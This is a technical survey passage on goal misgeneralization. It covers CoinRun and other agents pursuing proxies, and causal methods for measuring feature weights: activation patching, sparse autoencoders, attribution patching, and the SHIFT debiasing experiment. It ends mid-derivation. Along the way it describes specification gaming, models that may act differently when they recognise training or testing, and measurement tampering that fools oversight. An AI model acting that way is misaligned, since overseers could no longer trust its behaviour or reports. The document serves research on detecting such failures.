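# Telling a Learned Policy's Intended Goal from a Correlated Proxy by Causal Tests on Its Features

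## Goals, proxies and why training performance cannot tell them apart

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system, in a situation unlike those in its training, keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what its designers wanted. This can happen when the intended goal and an easier cue coincide throughout training, because a system that follows the cue then scores just as well as one that pursues the goal. To try to learn which one drives the system, some researchers propose changing one internal quantity of the trained network at a time and measuring how far the decision moves. Others doubt that this works or that anyone needs it. The standard small example is a video game.

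In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, the only reward available, and ended the episode. A program generated 100,000 training levels, so the agent could not rely on memorized routes and had to learn to play. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

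After training, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still cleared obstacles and avoided enemies, but it ran to the end of the level and often left the coin behind. The usual summary, that the agent ignored the coin, is nearly right. A player who cannot see the coin will still run into it sometimes, and the researchers worked out how often by treating the coin as invisible. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so it was mostly pursuing the end of the level and perhaps, to a small degree, the coin.

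A *policy* is a trained system's rule for turning what it observes into actions or other outputs. In this example, it turns pixels into moves. An image classifier is a simple case, whose policy only outputs a label. The *intended goal* is what the designers wanted the policy to act on or bring about, which here is getting the coin. A *proxy* is something that agrees with the intended goal in training but can differ from it elsewhere, such as getting to the right-hand end. A proxy that is easier to learn than the goal is a *shortcut*. The original training levels are *ambiguous data* because the goal and the proxy call for the same output in all of them. A level with the coin on a ledge halfway along is a *disagreement case* because the goal and the proxy call for different outputs there.

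The last term, *feature*, means a direction, channel or unit in the network's activations (the numbers its internal units take on as it processes an input) that stands for some property of the input or situation. A coin feature, if there is one, is inside the network and is distinct from the coin on the screen. The distinction matters because a network could register the coin without the coin affecting where the agent goes.

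### Losing the goal and keeping the skill

When a system fails in a new situation, it usually stops doing anything sensible. Less often, it competently pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent's task was to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of competence. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent still avoided the obstacles but followed the anti-expert, losing points at one sphere after another. It did this even though it could observe its own past reward, and it scored worse than it would have by standing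 still.

Shah and colleagues' definition requires that, in the new setting, the model is still capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour does not fit that goal and does fit another. "Capable" means roughly that a little tuning would get the model to do the task well, though they call this part provisional. Without the capability condition, any system too weak for its job would count.

Langosco and colleagues make the same cut with probabilities. They compare two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$ through the environment. Under one, the policy is an agent pursuing some reward function $R$. Under the other it is a "device", a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal behind it. Each explanation averages over its candidates, weighted by a prior $\eta$:

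$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and yet, on average over its paths, $p_{\rm agt}$ (the probability of a path if an agent produced it) exceeds $p_{\rm dev}$ (the probability if a device did). In a small grid world, paths that went directly to where the goal used to be had a negative log probability of 14.1 as an agent's and 30 as a device's (lower means more probable). Paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route had values of 72 and 69, so the device explanation fit slightly better. The calculation quickly becomes intractable as environments grow, and in practice people judge by watching the policy act.

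Both definitions depend only on behaviour. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that theirs does not require the model to represent a goal internally. A policy that reliably runs to the right meets both definitions whatever its network computes, so there may or may not be a goal representation for a causal test to find.

Because of this distinction, the usual remedy for weak performance can backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to actions and one of what is rewarding. A better world model reduces blunders, but it also makes the policy more competent at achieving the wrong goal if the reward model is biased.

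### What kinds of thing become proxies

The CoinRun agent's proxy was to move right. Going to the wall would explain its behavior in ordinary levels equally well, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached such a wall 114 times and carried straight on each time. The network also had a second output, the "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and is used in training to improve the actions. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and was not discernibly affected by whether a coin was visible. The network had therefore learned two different proxies, one in the part that chooses actions and another in the part that estimates reward, and normal play would not have revealed either of them.

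A proxy can also be a second visible property of the target. In one maze experiment, the reward was always a yellow diagonal line, placed at random so that the agent could not rely on its location. In a companion maze, the reward was a cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the policy learned to go to the corner. When the researchers tested the first agent with a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, since the same policy would have generalized as intended if they had wanted yellow things. The training data cannot show which goal they had in mind, because every reward was both yellow and a line.

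In Keys and Chests, the agent came to pursue an instrumental goal, something useful only as a step towards the real goal, for its own sake. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

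Langosco and colleagues suggest that a learner may settle on one of these proxies, even when the reward favours the real goal at least as much, because the proxy rests on features that are simpler or better suited to the network's inductive biases, or because it comes up more often than the reward, as keys do. The necessary conditions they give are that training is varied enough to produce real skill, and that some proxy tracks the goal in training but not later. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so the goal a policy learns depends a good deal on the learner's inductive biases.

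### Goodhart's law and misspecified rewards

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the *regressional* kind, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest proxy value also selects for noise. The top scorer in an exam is probably good and probably also lucky. The *extremal* kind arises when selection reaches a range where the proxy no longer relates to the goal as it did before. A wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits, so its readings stop tracking the damage. In the *causal* kind, someone changes the proxy in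 a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a teacher who raises grades by altering them. The *adversarial* kind requires a second party with its own aims. The usual example is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

A policy that has learned a proxy is closest to the extremal case, in particular what Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime, where the relationship between proxy and goal held in training but is different where the policy now acts. CoinRun fits this imperfectly, because the experimenters moved the coin away from the wall and the policy did not adapt; the change did not result from optimization. A better fit is a grid world that Shah and colleagues describe, where an agent collects apples for reward and shields to fend off monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present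 and shields were worth having. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, so the agent's own success caused the change in regime. None of these agents illustrates the adversarial case, which would need something like a policy that behaves well in training because it is in training.

Goodhart's law covers both a proxy that the designers wrote into the reward and one that the policy picked up although the reward was right, and the two need different repairs. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a student rewarded for good homework copies it from someone else. The reward is the proxy in that case, so a better reward would help. CoinRun's reward was correct in every level,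 including the test levels, so its proxy was of the second kind. Langosco and colleagues suggest telling the two problems apart by the policy's score on the reward function, which is high if the policy games a bad specification and low if it has misgeneralized and the situation changes. A system can have both problems, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, when a flawed objective also generalizes badly.

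### What training performance leaves open

Shah and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, may both score well on the training data yet behave differently on new data. Training can arrive at either one, depending on the learning method's biases and on chance factors such as the random starting values.

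Suppose $\theta_1$ gives a policy that seeks the coin and $\theta_2$ gives one that runs right. Both reach the coin on the training levels, because it always lies at the right-hand end. The agent's movements therefore correlate equally with the position of the coin and the position of the end. Testing on fresh levels from the same generator doesn't help, since the coin lies at the end of those too. A high correlation between what a policy does and what its designers want is therefore weak evidence that the policy does it *for that reason*. Telling the two policies apart requires breaking the correlation between coin and end, either outside the network, by building disagreement cases in which the two goals call for different actions, or inside it, by changing one feature and leaving the other alone.

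Training can still settle on a proxy when some of the training levels distinguish it from the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this for training sets in which a fraction $\alpha$ of levels are disagreement cases. With returns scaled from 0 to 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the ambiguous levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Real training only gets within some $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the proxy policy is an acceptable end point. Now suppose disagreement cases make up a fraction $\beta$ of the levels after deployment, and the policy loses more than $C$ on each of them by pursuing the proxy. Its average loss is then more than $\beta C$, which may be most of the available reward. The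 theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

### The problem in 2025 and 2026

The earlier CoinRun experiments used small networks and cartoon levels, and deliberately correlated the goal with a proxy. Recent work studies the same problem in other settings. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this problem generally as "goal-environment ambiguity" and states a lemma that training in an environment ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other environments.

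*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a mixture of fixed policies with weights $w_i$, where policy $i$ earns average reward $r_i$ in training and reinforcement learning adjusts only the weights. With the standard softmax parameterization of the weights, the upward push on policy $i$ is $w_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the whole mixture. The weights of policies that earn less than the best shrink toward zero. Between two policies that earn the same top reward, the one with the larger weight gets the larger push, so its lead grows. If a coin-seeker and a right-runner were two such policies, training would amplify the model's initial preference between them and never reverse it.

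Barzdukas and colleagues use a small language model that they first trained to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses the same questions when they are labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A-questions alone raised accuracy on them from 0.40 to 0.63 but reduced accuracy on B-questions from 0.40 to zero, because the model now answered as Alice nearly every time. They built this split in by hand and do not claim that natural failures look like it. They study it because frontier models can often tell a test from real use, so their behaviour could also depend on whether they recognise a task as training.

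Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which cue an agent will follow. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, most of them on two different targets in succession, and then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Agents often kept pursuing a feature they had learned in the first stage even when the second target lacked it, so the latest training task is not enough to predict what an agent will pursue. Shape generally influenced choices more than colour did, the opposite of the 2022 yellow gem result. Brown and Young attribute this to the biases of convolutional networks, the standard design for images, and caution that they tested one architecture in one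 toy domain with a single random seed per agent. But the 2022 agent was also a convolutional network, so the type of network cannot be the whole explanation.

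## How a feature's causal weight is defined and measured

Suppose a researcher records the CoinRun agent's activations on training levels and finds a channel that is high whenever a coin is on the screen. The agent also heads right whenever the channel is high, but since the coin is always at the wall in those levels, this does not show that the channel drives the movement. The researcher can test this with an intervention that changes the channel's value while the screen stays the same. If the agent's moves don't change, the policy isn't using that channel to decide where to go.

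Judea Pearl's *do*-notation distinguishes these two kinds of evidence. Let $a$ be the channel's activation and $y$ a move to the right. $P(y\mid a=v)$ is how often the agent moves right when the channel happens to have the value $v$, so it also reflects whatever usually accompanies $v$, such as a wall. $P(y\mid \mathrm{do}(a=v))$ is how often the agent moves right when someone sets the channel to $v$, regardless of what is on the screen. Setting the value cuts the channel off from its usual causes, so any change in the moves must come from the channel. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can do this by overwriting one activation and recomputing everything that depends on it, whereas an epidemiologist can rarely set a variable of interest.

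*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the procedure with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model once on each prompt and saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run. The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and one word position with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the landmarks. If the answer stays "Rome", the model encoded the difference somewhere else.

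### The indirect effect

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure the importance of an internal activation by its *indirect effect*:

$$\mathrm{IE}(m;a;x_{\rm clean},x_{\rm patch}) = m\big(x_{\rm clean}\mid \mathrm{do}(a=a_{\rm patch})\big) - m(x_{\rm clean}).$$

The activation under study is $a$, and the measure $m$ is a single number computed from the network's output. Both terms are values of $m$ when the network runs on $x_{\rm clean}$. In the first, $a$ is forced to $a_{\rm patch}$, and in the second, $a$ keeps its ordinary value. The input $x_{\rm patch}$ is used only to obtain $a_{\rm patch}$, which is the value $a$ takes when the network processes $x_{\rm patch}$.

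In Marks and colleagues' example, the clean input is "The teacher", the patch input is "The teachers", and $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". If replacing one neuron's value with its value on the patch input raises $m$ from −3 to −1, that neuron has an indirect effect of 2. The effect is called indirect because the input affects the output through $a$. A direct effect bypasses $a$, and the total effect is the effect of changing the whole input.

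Often there is no natural second input. An image or a biography has no obvious counterpart that differs in one respect only. In that case Marks and colleagues set the activation to zero:

$$\mathrm{IE}(m;a;x) = m\big(x\mid \mathrm{do}(a=0)\big) - m(x).$$

If the score for moving right falls from 5 to 2 when a feature is zeroed, the feature's indirect effect is −3, so it had been contributing 3 to that score. A feature's *causal weight* is the size of this effect, usually averaged over many inputs. Sign conventions vary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtract the patched value from the clean one in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, so a positive number there means the replacement lowered the measure.

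### Choosing an output measure

An experimenter has to choose $m$ first, and a bad choice can hide a large effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the difference between two *logits*, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. For CoinRun, this could be the logit for moving right minus the logit for moving left, on a level with the coin behind the agent. Probabilities distort the comparison because adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is worse still because a contribution affects it only by changing the decision.

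The logit difference can mislead when an intervention simply damages the network. Damage tends to push the outputs towards uniform, which lowers the logit of the answer that had scored higher and makes the alternative seem to have gained. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

### Choosing the units, and how sparse autoencoders supply them

Next, the experimenter decides what counts as one unit. A single neuron is one option, but neurons tend to respond to several kinds of feature at once, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). If one neuron responds to both coins and walls, changing it changes how the network represents both. A channel of an image network, which is a set of units applying one filter across the whole picture, can have the same problem.

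A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

$$h = \sum_i f_i(h)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(h).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction of length one, and $f_i(h)$ is how strongly that direction is present, which is zero for most features on any given input. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(h)$ is the error, meaning whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimizes

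$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i(h)|,$$

where $\hat h$ is the sum without the error term and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. The first part favours accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but the count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise cheat by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $v_i$ to compensate. The penalty still has a side effect: it shrinks features that really are present. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping the $k$ largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

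Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation vectors have dimensions. They asked machine-learning researchers to rate how interpretable various units were, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen SAE features averaged 52.8, and randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6.

The error term accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues keep it in the calculation so that the sum equals $h$ exactly and the network behaves as before until someone intervenes. Setting feature $i$ to zero then replaces $h$ with $h-f_i(h)\,v_i$ and leaves the other features and the error unchanged. The error can have causal weight too, since removing it from the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) badly hurt the model's performance. Part of a goal or a proxy could therefore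 be in the error term, and intervening on the whole term would measure its effect without showing what it represented.

### Choosing a replacement value

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) presents zero, mean and resampled ablation as variants of one intervention that differ in the value the experimenter uses to replace the activation. Zero is the simplest choice, but it has no special meaning for most activations. If a neuron's activation normally ranges between 4 and 6, zero is an extreme value rather than an "off" state. This objection is weaker for SAE features, which are zero on most inputs.

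Mean ablation replaces a feature's value with its average over a dataset, which keeps the typical level and removes what was particular to this input. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled than zero ablation. It can mislead when a feature is usually in one state, because the average is then close to that state and the replacement changes little.

Resampled ablation replaces a feature's value with its value on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this in most situations, partly because it tends to leave the network in less unnatural states, but mainly because the experimenter can choose what to vary. In their example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in". Substituting activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, and substituting activations from an Italian version of the sentence shows where it handles the language. Switching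 between "in the city of" and "in the country of" shows where it handles the kind of fact requested.

The test therefore responds only to what differs between the two inputs. To measure the coin's weight, an experimenter would want two screens that differ only in the coin. Two ordinary CoinRun training levels won't work if the coin and the wall both move, and in ambiguous data the goal and the proxy always change together.

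The result also depends on the direction of the copying. An internal unit might switch on only when two others, A and B, are both on. Copying an "off" value for A into a run where both are on switches the unit off, revealing A's effect. Copying an "on" value for A into a run where both are off does nothing, because B is still off, so A looks irrelevant. If either A or B is enough by itself, turning A off in the first run has no effect, but turning it on in the second switches the unit on. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first direction as testing whether an activation is *necessary* to maintain a behaviour, and the second as testing whether it is *sufficient* to restore it.

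This kind of redundancy occurs in real language models. Some attention heads (components that move information between word positions) take over a function only when researchers ablate the head that normally performs it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablation showed only about 30% of what the original head had been doing. A small causal weight can therefore mean either that a feature does little or that other parts of the network compensate when it is removed.

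### Running the network and averaging

After choosing the measure, unit and value, the experimenter runs the network, overwrites the unit with that value, lets every later layer recompute, and records the change in $m$. This change is the unit's indirect effect for that input. For sentences built on a common template, Marks and colleagues average a feature's effect at each word position across inputs. For free text, where word positions don't correspond between passages, they first sum the feature's effects over all positions in each passage and then average across passages.

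Averaging a feature's effect over inputs can hide it, because opposite effects cancel. If a feature pushes the agent right on half the levels and left on the other half, its mean effect on "moving right" may be zero. Measuring the push towards the correct answer, as Marks and colleagues do for classifiers, or taking absolute values, avoids this. The average also doesn't show how the effect is spread across inputs. A mean of 0.1 could be 0.1 everywhere, or 10 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest, and inputs where the goal and proxy disagree may be that rare. Barez and colleagues propose also reporting the share of inputs on which the effect exceeds some threshold, which would distinguish these two cases.

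### Two cheaper estimates

An exact indirect effect costs one run of the network per feature per input, and a large dictionary makes that unaffordable. *Attribution patching* replaces the separate runs with a straight-line approximation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\rm atp} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a=a_{\rm clean}}\cdot(a_{\rm patch}-a_{\rm clean}).$$

The gradient $\nabla_a m$ is how fast $m$ changes as $a$ moves slightly away from its clean value. Multiplying it by the distance to the patch value gives the change in $m$ that would result if the slope stayed constant. Two forward passes, one per input, give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every feature.

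The slope often does not stay constant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a one-variable example, equivalent to $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 1 to 0 changes $f$ by 0.993, nearly its whole range, but the slope at $x=1$ is only 0.034, so the estimate makes the input look almost irrelevant. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains that the same problem occurs with a fully activated neuron, where a small nudge has no effect but removing the neuron would. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that in small transformers at the end of training, the estimates were even anti-correlated with the measured effects. These failures matter for detecting a proxy because the gradient may be close to zero when a policy follows its proxy with complete confidence.

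*Integrated gradients* reduces the problem by taking the slope at several points between the two values and averaging:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\rm ig} = \Big(\frac1N\sum_{\alpha}\nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\rm clean}+(1-\alpha)a_{\rm patch}}\Big)\cdot(a_{\rm patch}-a_{\rm clean}).$$

Marks and colleagues use $N=10$ evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9. The number of passes rises with $N$ and with the depth of the network, because two features cannot share a pass if one feeds into the other. The result still depends on the chosen endpoints.

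When Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs, attribution patching was mostly accurate. Its exceptions were the earliest block of neurons and the early residual stream, where it underestimated the effect, and integrated gradients did much better there. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer an analysis that may explain the pattern. For a change $\delta$ in the activation, the error of the straight-line estimate is

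$$E = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta + \text{a smaller remainder},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$ with respect to $a$, so it reflects how the slope changes. They found that the curvature comes mainly from the network downstream of the unit and not from the unit itself. It was between 2 and 66 times the unit's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Early layers have the most network downstream of them.

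Zhang and Wang divide the size of the quadratic term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 0 means the estimate is probably sound, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the quadratic term back corrects much of the error and takes about three times the compute of a single backward pass. The difference in compute matters most for bigger models, since integrated gradients needed roughly 25 days of GPU time per task above 8 billion parameters. Researchers usually use the estimates to search for candidates, then test a short list by direct intervention. If only one goal feature and one proxy feature remain, there is little reason to skip direct intervention.

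### A policy with two features

The difference between behaviour and causal weight is easiest to see in a policy small enough to work out by hand. Let the goal $g$ and the proxy $p$ each be +1 or −1, with both values equally common. They agree in 98 of 100 training cases. The policy computes the score

$$s = 0.2g+1.8p$$

and outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. When $g$ and $p$ agree, the score is 2.0 or −2.0 and the decision matches both. When they disagree, the score is 1.6 or −1.6 with the sign of $p$. The decision therefore matches the goal 98% of the time, and every disagreement case goes to the proxy.

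| Measurement | Goal $g$ | Proxy $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the score | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Change in score when flipped | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Decisions that flipping reverses | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Change in score when set to zero | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Decisions that zeroing reverses | 0 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

The correlations barely differ, though the proxy's causal weight is nine times the goal's. The last row shows how counting changed decisions can make an important feature look minor. Zeroing the proxy changes only two decisions, but the goal's small weight now determines all 100, and the policy gets every one right. Ablation can therefore repair a policy as well as diagnose it. Marks and colleagues tried this kind of repair on a profession classifier that relied on gender.

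The measured effect also depends on the replacement value here. Both values of $p$ are equally common, so its mean is zero and mean ablation is the same as zero ablation. If $p$ were +1 in 90% of cases, its mean would be 0.8, and mean ablation would change the score by only 0.36 in each of those cases and by 3.24 in each of the others.

Because the score is linear in $g$ and $p$, attribution patching gives both weights exactly. It is no longer exact if the output measure is the probability of answering +1, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Starting from $g=p=+1$, flipping the proxy lowers this probability from 0.88 to 0.17, a change of −0.71. Attribution patching estimates −0.38, about half the true change, while integrated gradients with ten points gives −0.72. Zhang and Wang's reliability score is about 1.4, which correctly marks the attribution patching estimate as unreliable, but their one-step correction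 overshoots to −0.90. They anticipate this for large changes and recommend splitting the correction into several smaller steps.

Now let $g$ and $p$ agree in all 100 cases. With weights $w_g$ and $w_p$, the score is always $(w_g+w_p)\,g$, so behaviour on the training data determines only the sum of the weights, 2.0. Weights of 0.2 and 1.8 produce the same outputs as weights of 1.0 and 1.0, or of 2.0 and 0. If the score is visible and known to be a weighted sum, a single case where $g$ and $p$ disagree would be enough to calculate both weights. The score of −1.6 at $g=+1$, $p=-1$ gives $w_p-w_g=1.6$, which can be combined with the sum to solve for each weight. If only the decision is visible, the same case would show only which weight is larger.

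An intervention can separate the goal's and the proxy's contributions to the sum without an input on which they disagree. If the network stores $g$ and $p$ in separate activations, the experimenter can reverse the proxy's activation and leave the goal's unchanged, which moves the score from 2.0 to −1.6. No training input produces that combination of activations, which makes the method useful but also leads some to distrust it. If the network instead has one activation that stands for both, with a weight of 2.0, reversing it moves the score by 4.0 but doesn't show how much of that change is due to the goal.

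### What a causal weight does not establish

The features in the two-feature policy were already labelled. In a trained network, a researcher who finds that a direction in some layer has a large causal weight must still work out what it represents. Sharkey and colleagues treat breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the description as separate steps. A causal weight does not supply the description. Marks and colleagues had people describe features from the text that activated them most and the words whose probabilities changed most under ablation. Even so, the raters tended to describe a feature by topic, such as text about politics, and to overlook its grammatical role, such as marking plural nouns. Ambiguous data makes labelling harder because any feature that is active when the coin is in view is also active near the wall. Telling a coin feature from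 a wall feature requires images in which the coin and the wall are apart, even if nobody needs to compute the policy's decision on those images.

A feature may also have a large weight because the network needs it for everything it does. Ablating a feature that helps the CoinRun agent locate itself on the screen would ruin both its coin-seeking and its wall-seeking. Barez and colleagues suggest dividing a feature's effect on the behaviour of interest by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. They also suggest comparing the ablation with ablations of the same number of random units.

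A causal weight measured on one set of inputs may not hold on others. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results concern the distribution of inputs the experimenter used. Marks and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem when they evaluated sets of features on new sentences. Components in the early layers typically handled specific words, which might not recur, so they started their evaluation at layer 2. A policy's weights could also depend on the input. It might compute $0.2g+1.8p$ whenever a wall is in view and give the coin most of the weight when there is none. Tests on training levels with a wall in view would find weights of 0.2 and 1.8 every time, but those weights would be wrong for an open field.

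## The view that internal features can reveal the proxy

A policy that relies on the wall only when a wall is in view would fail visibly in an open field. In 2024 Samuel Marks, who led the feature-circuit work described above, argued for looking inside networks by considering a case where nobody can run such a test. If a good model and a bad one give the same outputs on everything people can check, he argued, the only evidence left is how each model produces them. He uses the term *cognition-based oversight* for judging a model by whether it performs the intended computation.

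Marks starts from a problem with using human ratings to make models safe. Training on ratings would be enough if the highest-rated models all behaved well everywhere, but ratings mostly measure approval, and a model can earn approval with outputs that are bad in ways the rater doesn't notice. He put a 5–10% chance on this causing an existential catastrophe, without claiming that anyone had yet observed a case.

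Most proposals for supervising such models get the good and the bad model to produce different outputs and then try to identify the better one. For instance, two models might debate in front of a judge, or a model might have to break its reasoning into steps that people can check. Marks considers this a promising main approach. Cognition-based oversight is for situations where that approach can't work because the models' outputs don't differ in any way that people can judge.

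Marks and colleagues argue more generally that a proxy is a problem because nobody intended the policy to use it, however well it predicts the training labels. Nearly all earlier methods for removing proxies need labelled data in which the proxy predicts the labels less well than the goal does, and such data may not exist. If the examples of each class come from a different source, for instance, the source will predict the class perfectly.

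### Two classifiers that always agree

To make the problem precise, Marks reduced it to classifiers. His test problem, *discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers*, involves a task distribution $D$, which covers everything the classifiers may have to label, and an ambiguous part of it, $D_a$. On the ambiguous part the two classifiers always agree:

$$C_1(x)=C_2(x)\quad\text{for all } x\sim D_a.$$

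One network produces its labels in the intended way and the other doesn't. The investigator has to say which will be more accurate on the whole of $D$. The investigator may record and change the networks' activations on inputs from $D_a$, but may not see a correctly labelled disagreement case, because that would reveal the answer.

In the *hard* form of the problem, the investigator sees no inputs from the task outside $D_a$, but can use general material, such as the text a language model learned from. In the *relaxed* form, the investigator can look at disagreement cases but isn't given the correct labels. The relaxed form would be trivial for CoinRun, since anyone who sees a coin on a ledge knows where the agent should go. It becomes difficult when people cannot supply the labels themselves.

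Measurement tampering is such a case. Suppose one classifier reports whether the contents of a vault are safe, and another reports whether the vault's cameras show them as safe. The two agree until someone tampers with the cameras, and a person watching the recording may be unable to tell. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has built a benchmark of such cases. It includes trusted examples, where the measurements match reality, and unlabelled examples, where they may not.

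Marks thinks examining internal features should help most in this case. The bad classifier's output depends on information about the cameras for every input, while the good classifier doesn't need it. The investigator therefore only has to check whether the output depends on that information, which is probably much easier than checking whether a recording is genuine. Marks is far less hopeful about telling a classifier of true statements from a classifier of what clever people believe, because their features may be as hard to tell apart as their behaviour.

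### The biographies experiment

Marks and colleagues tested their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), on a simple case of the hard form of the problem. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. The ambiguous set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. For evaluation, they kept a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

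They turned Pythia-70M into a classifier by training a linear output layer on its activations for the ambiguous set. The intended goal was to recognise the profession. On the balanced set, the classifier's labels matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender, the proxy.

With SHIFT, the researchers had to discover this without the balanced set. They estimated how much zeroing each SAE feature would change the classifier's loss on the correct label for the ambiguous biographies, and kept the 67 features whose effect was above a threshold. A person then interpreted each feature from the passages that activated it and the words it affected, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Some of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. The researchers set the 55 features to zero and, in one variant, also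 retrained the output layer on the same ambiguous biographies with those features still off.

The table gives the results on the balanced set in per cent. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50 in the gender column. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Disagreement cases (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
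| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 91.1 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 52.3 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 84.2 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 93.6 |

The last column follows from the first two. For a male professor or a female nurse, a label is either right about both profession and gender or wrong about both. For a male nurse or a female professor, it is right about exactly one. Let $a$ be the accuracy on the former groups and $d$ the profession accuracy on the latter, which are the disagreement cases. Then

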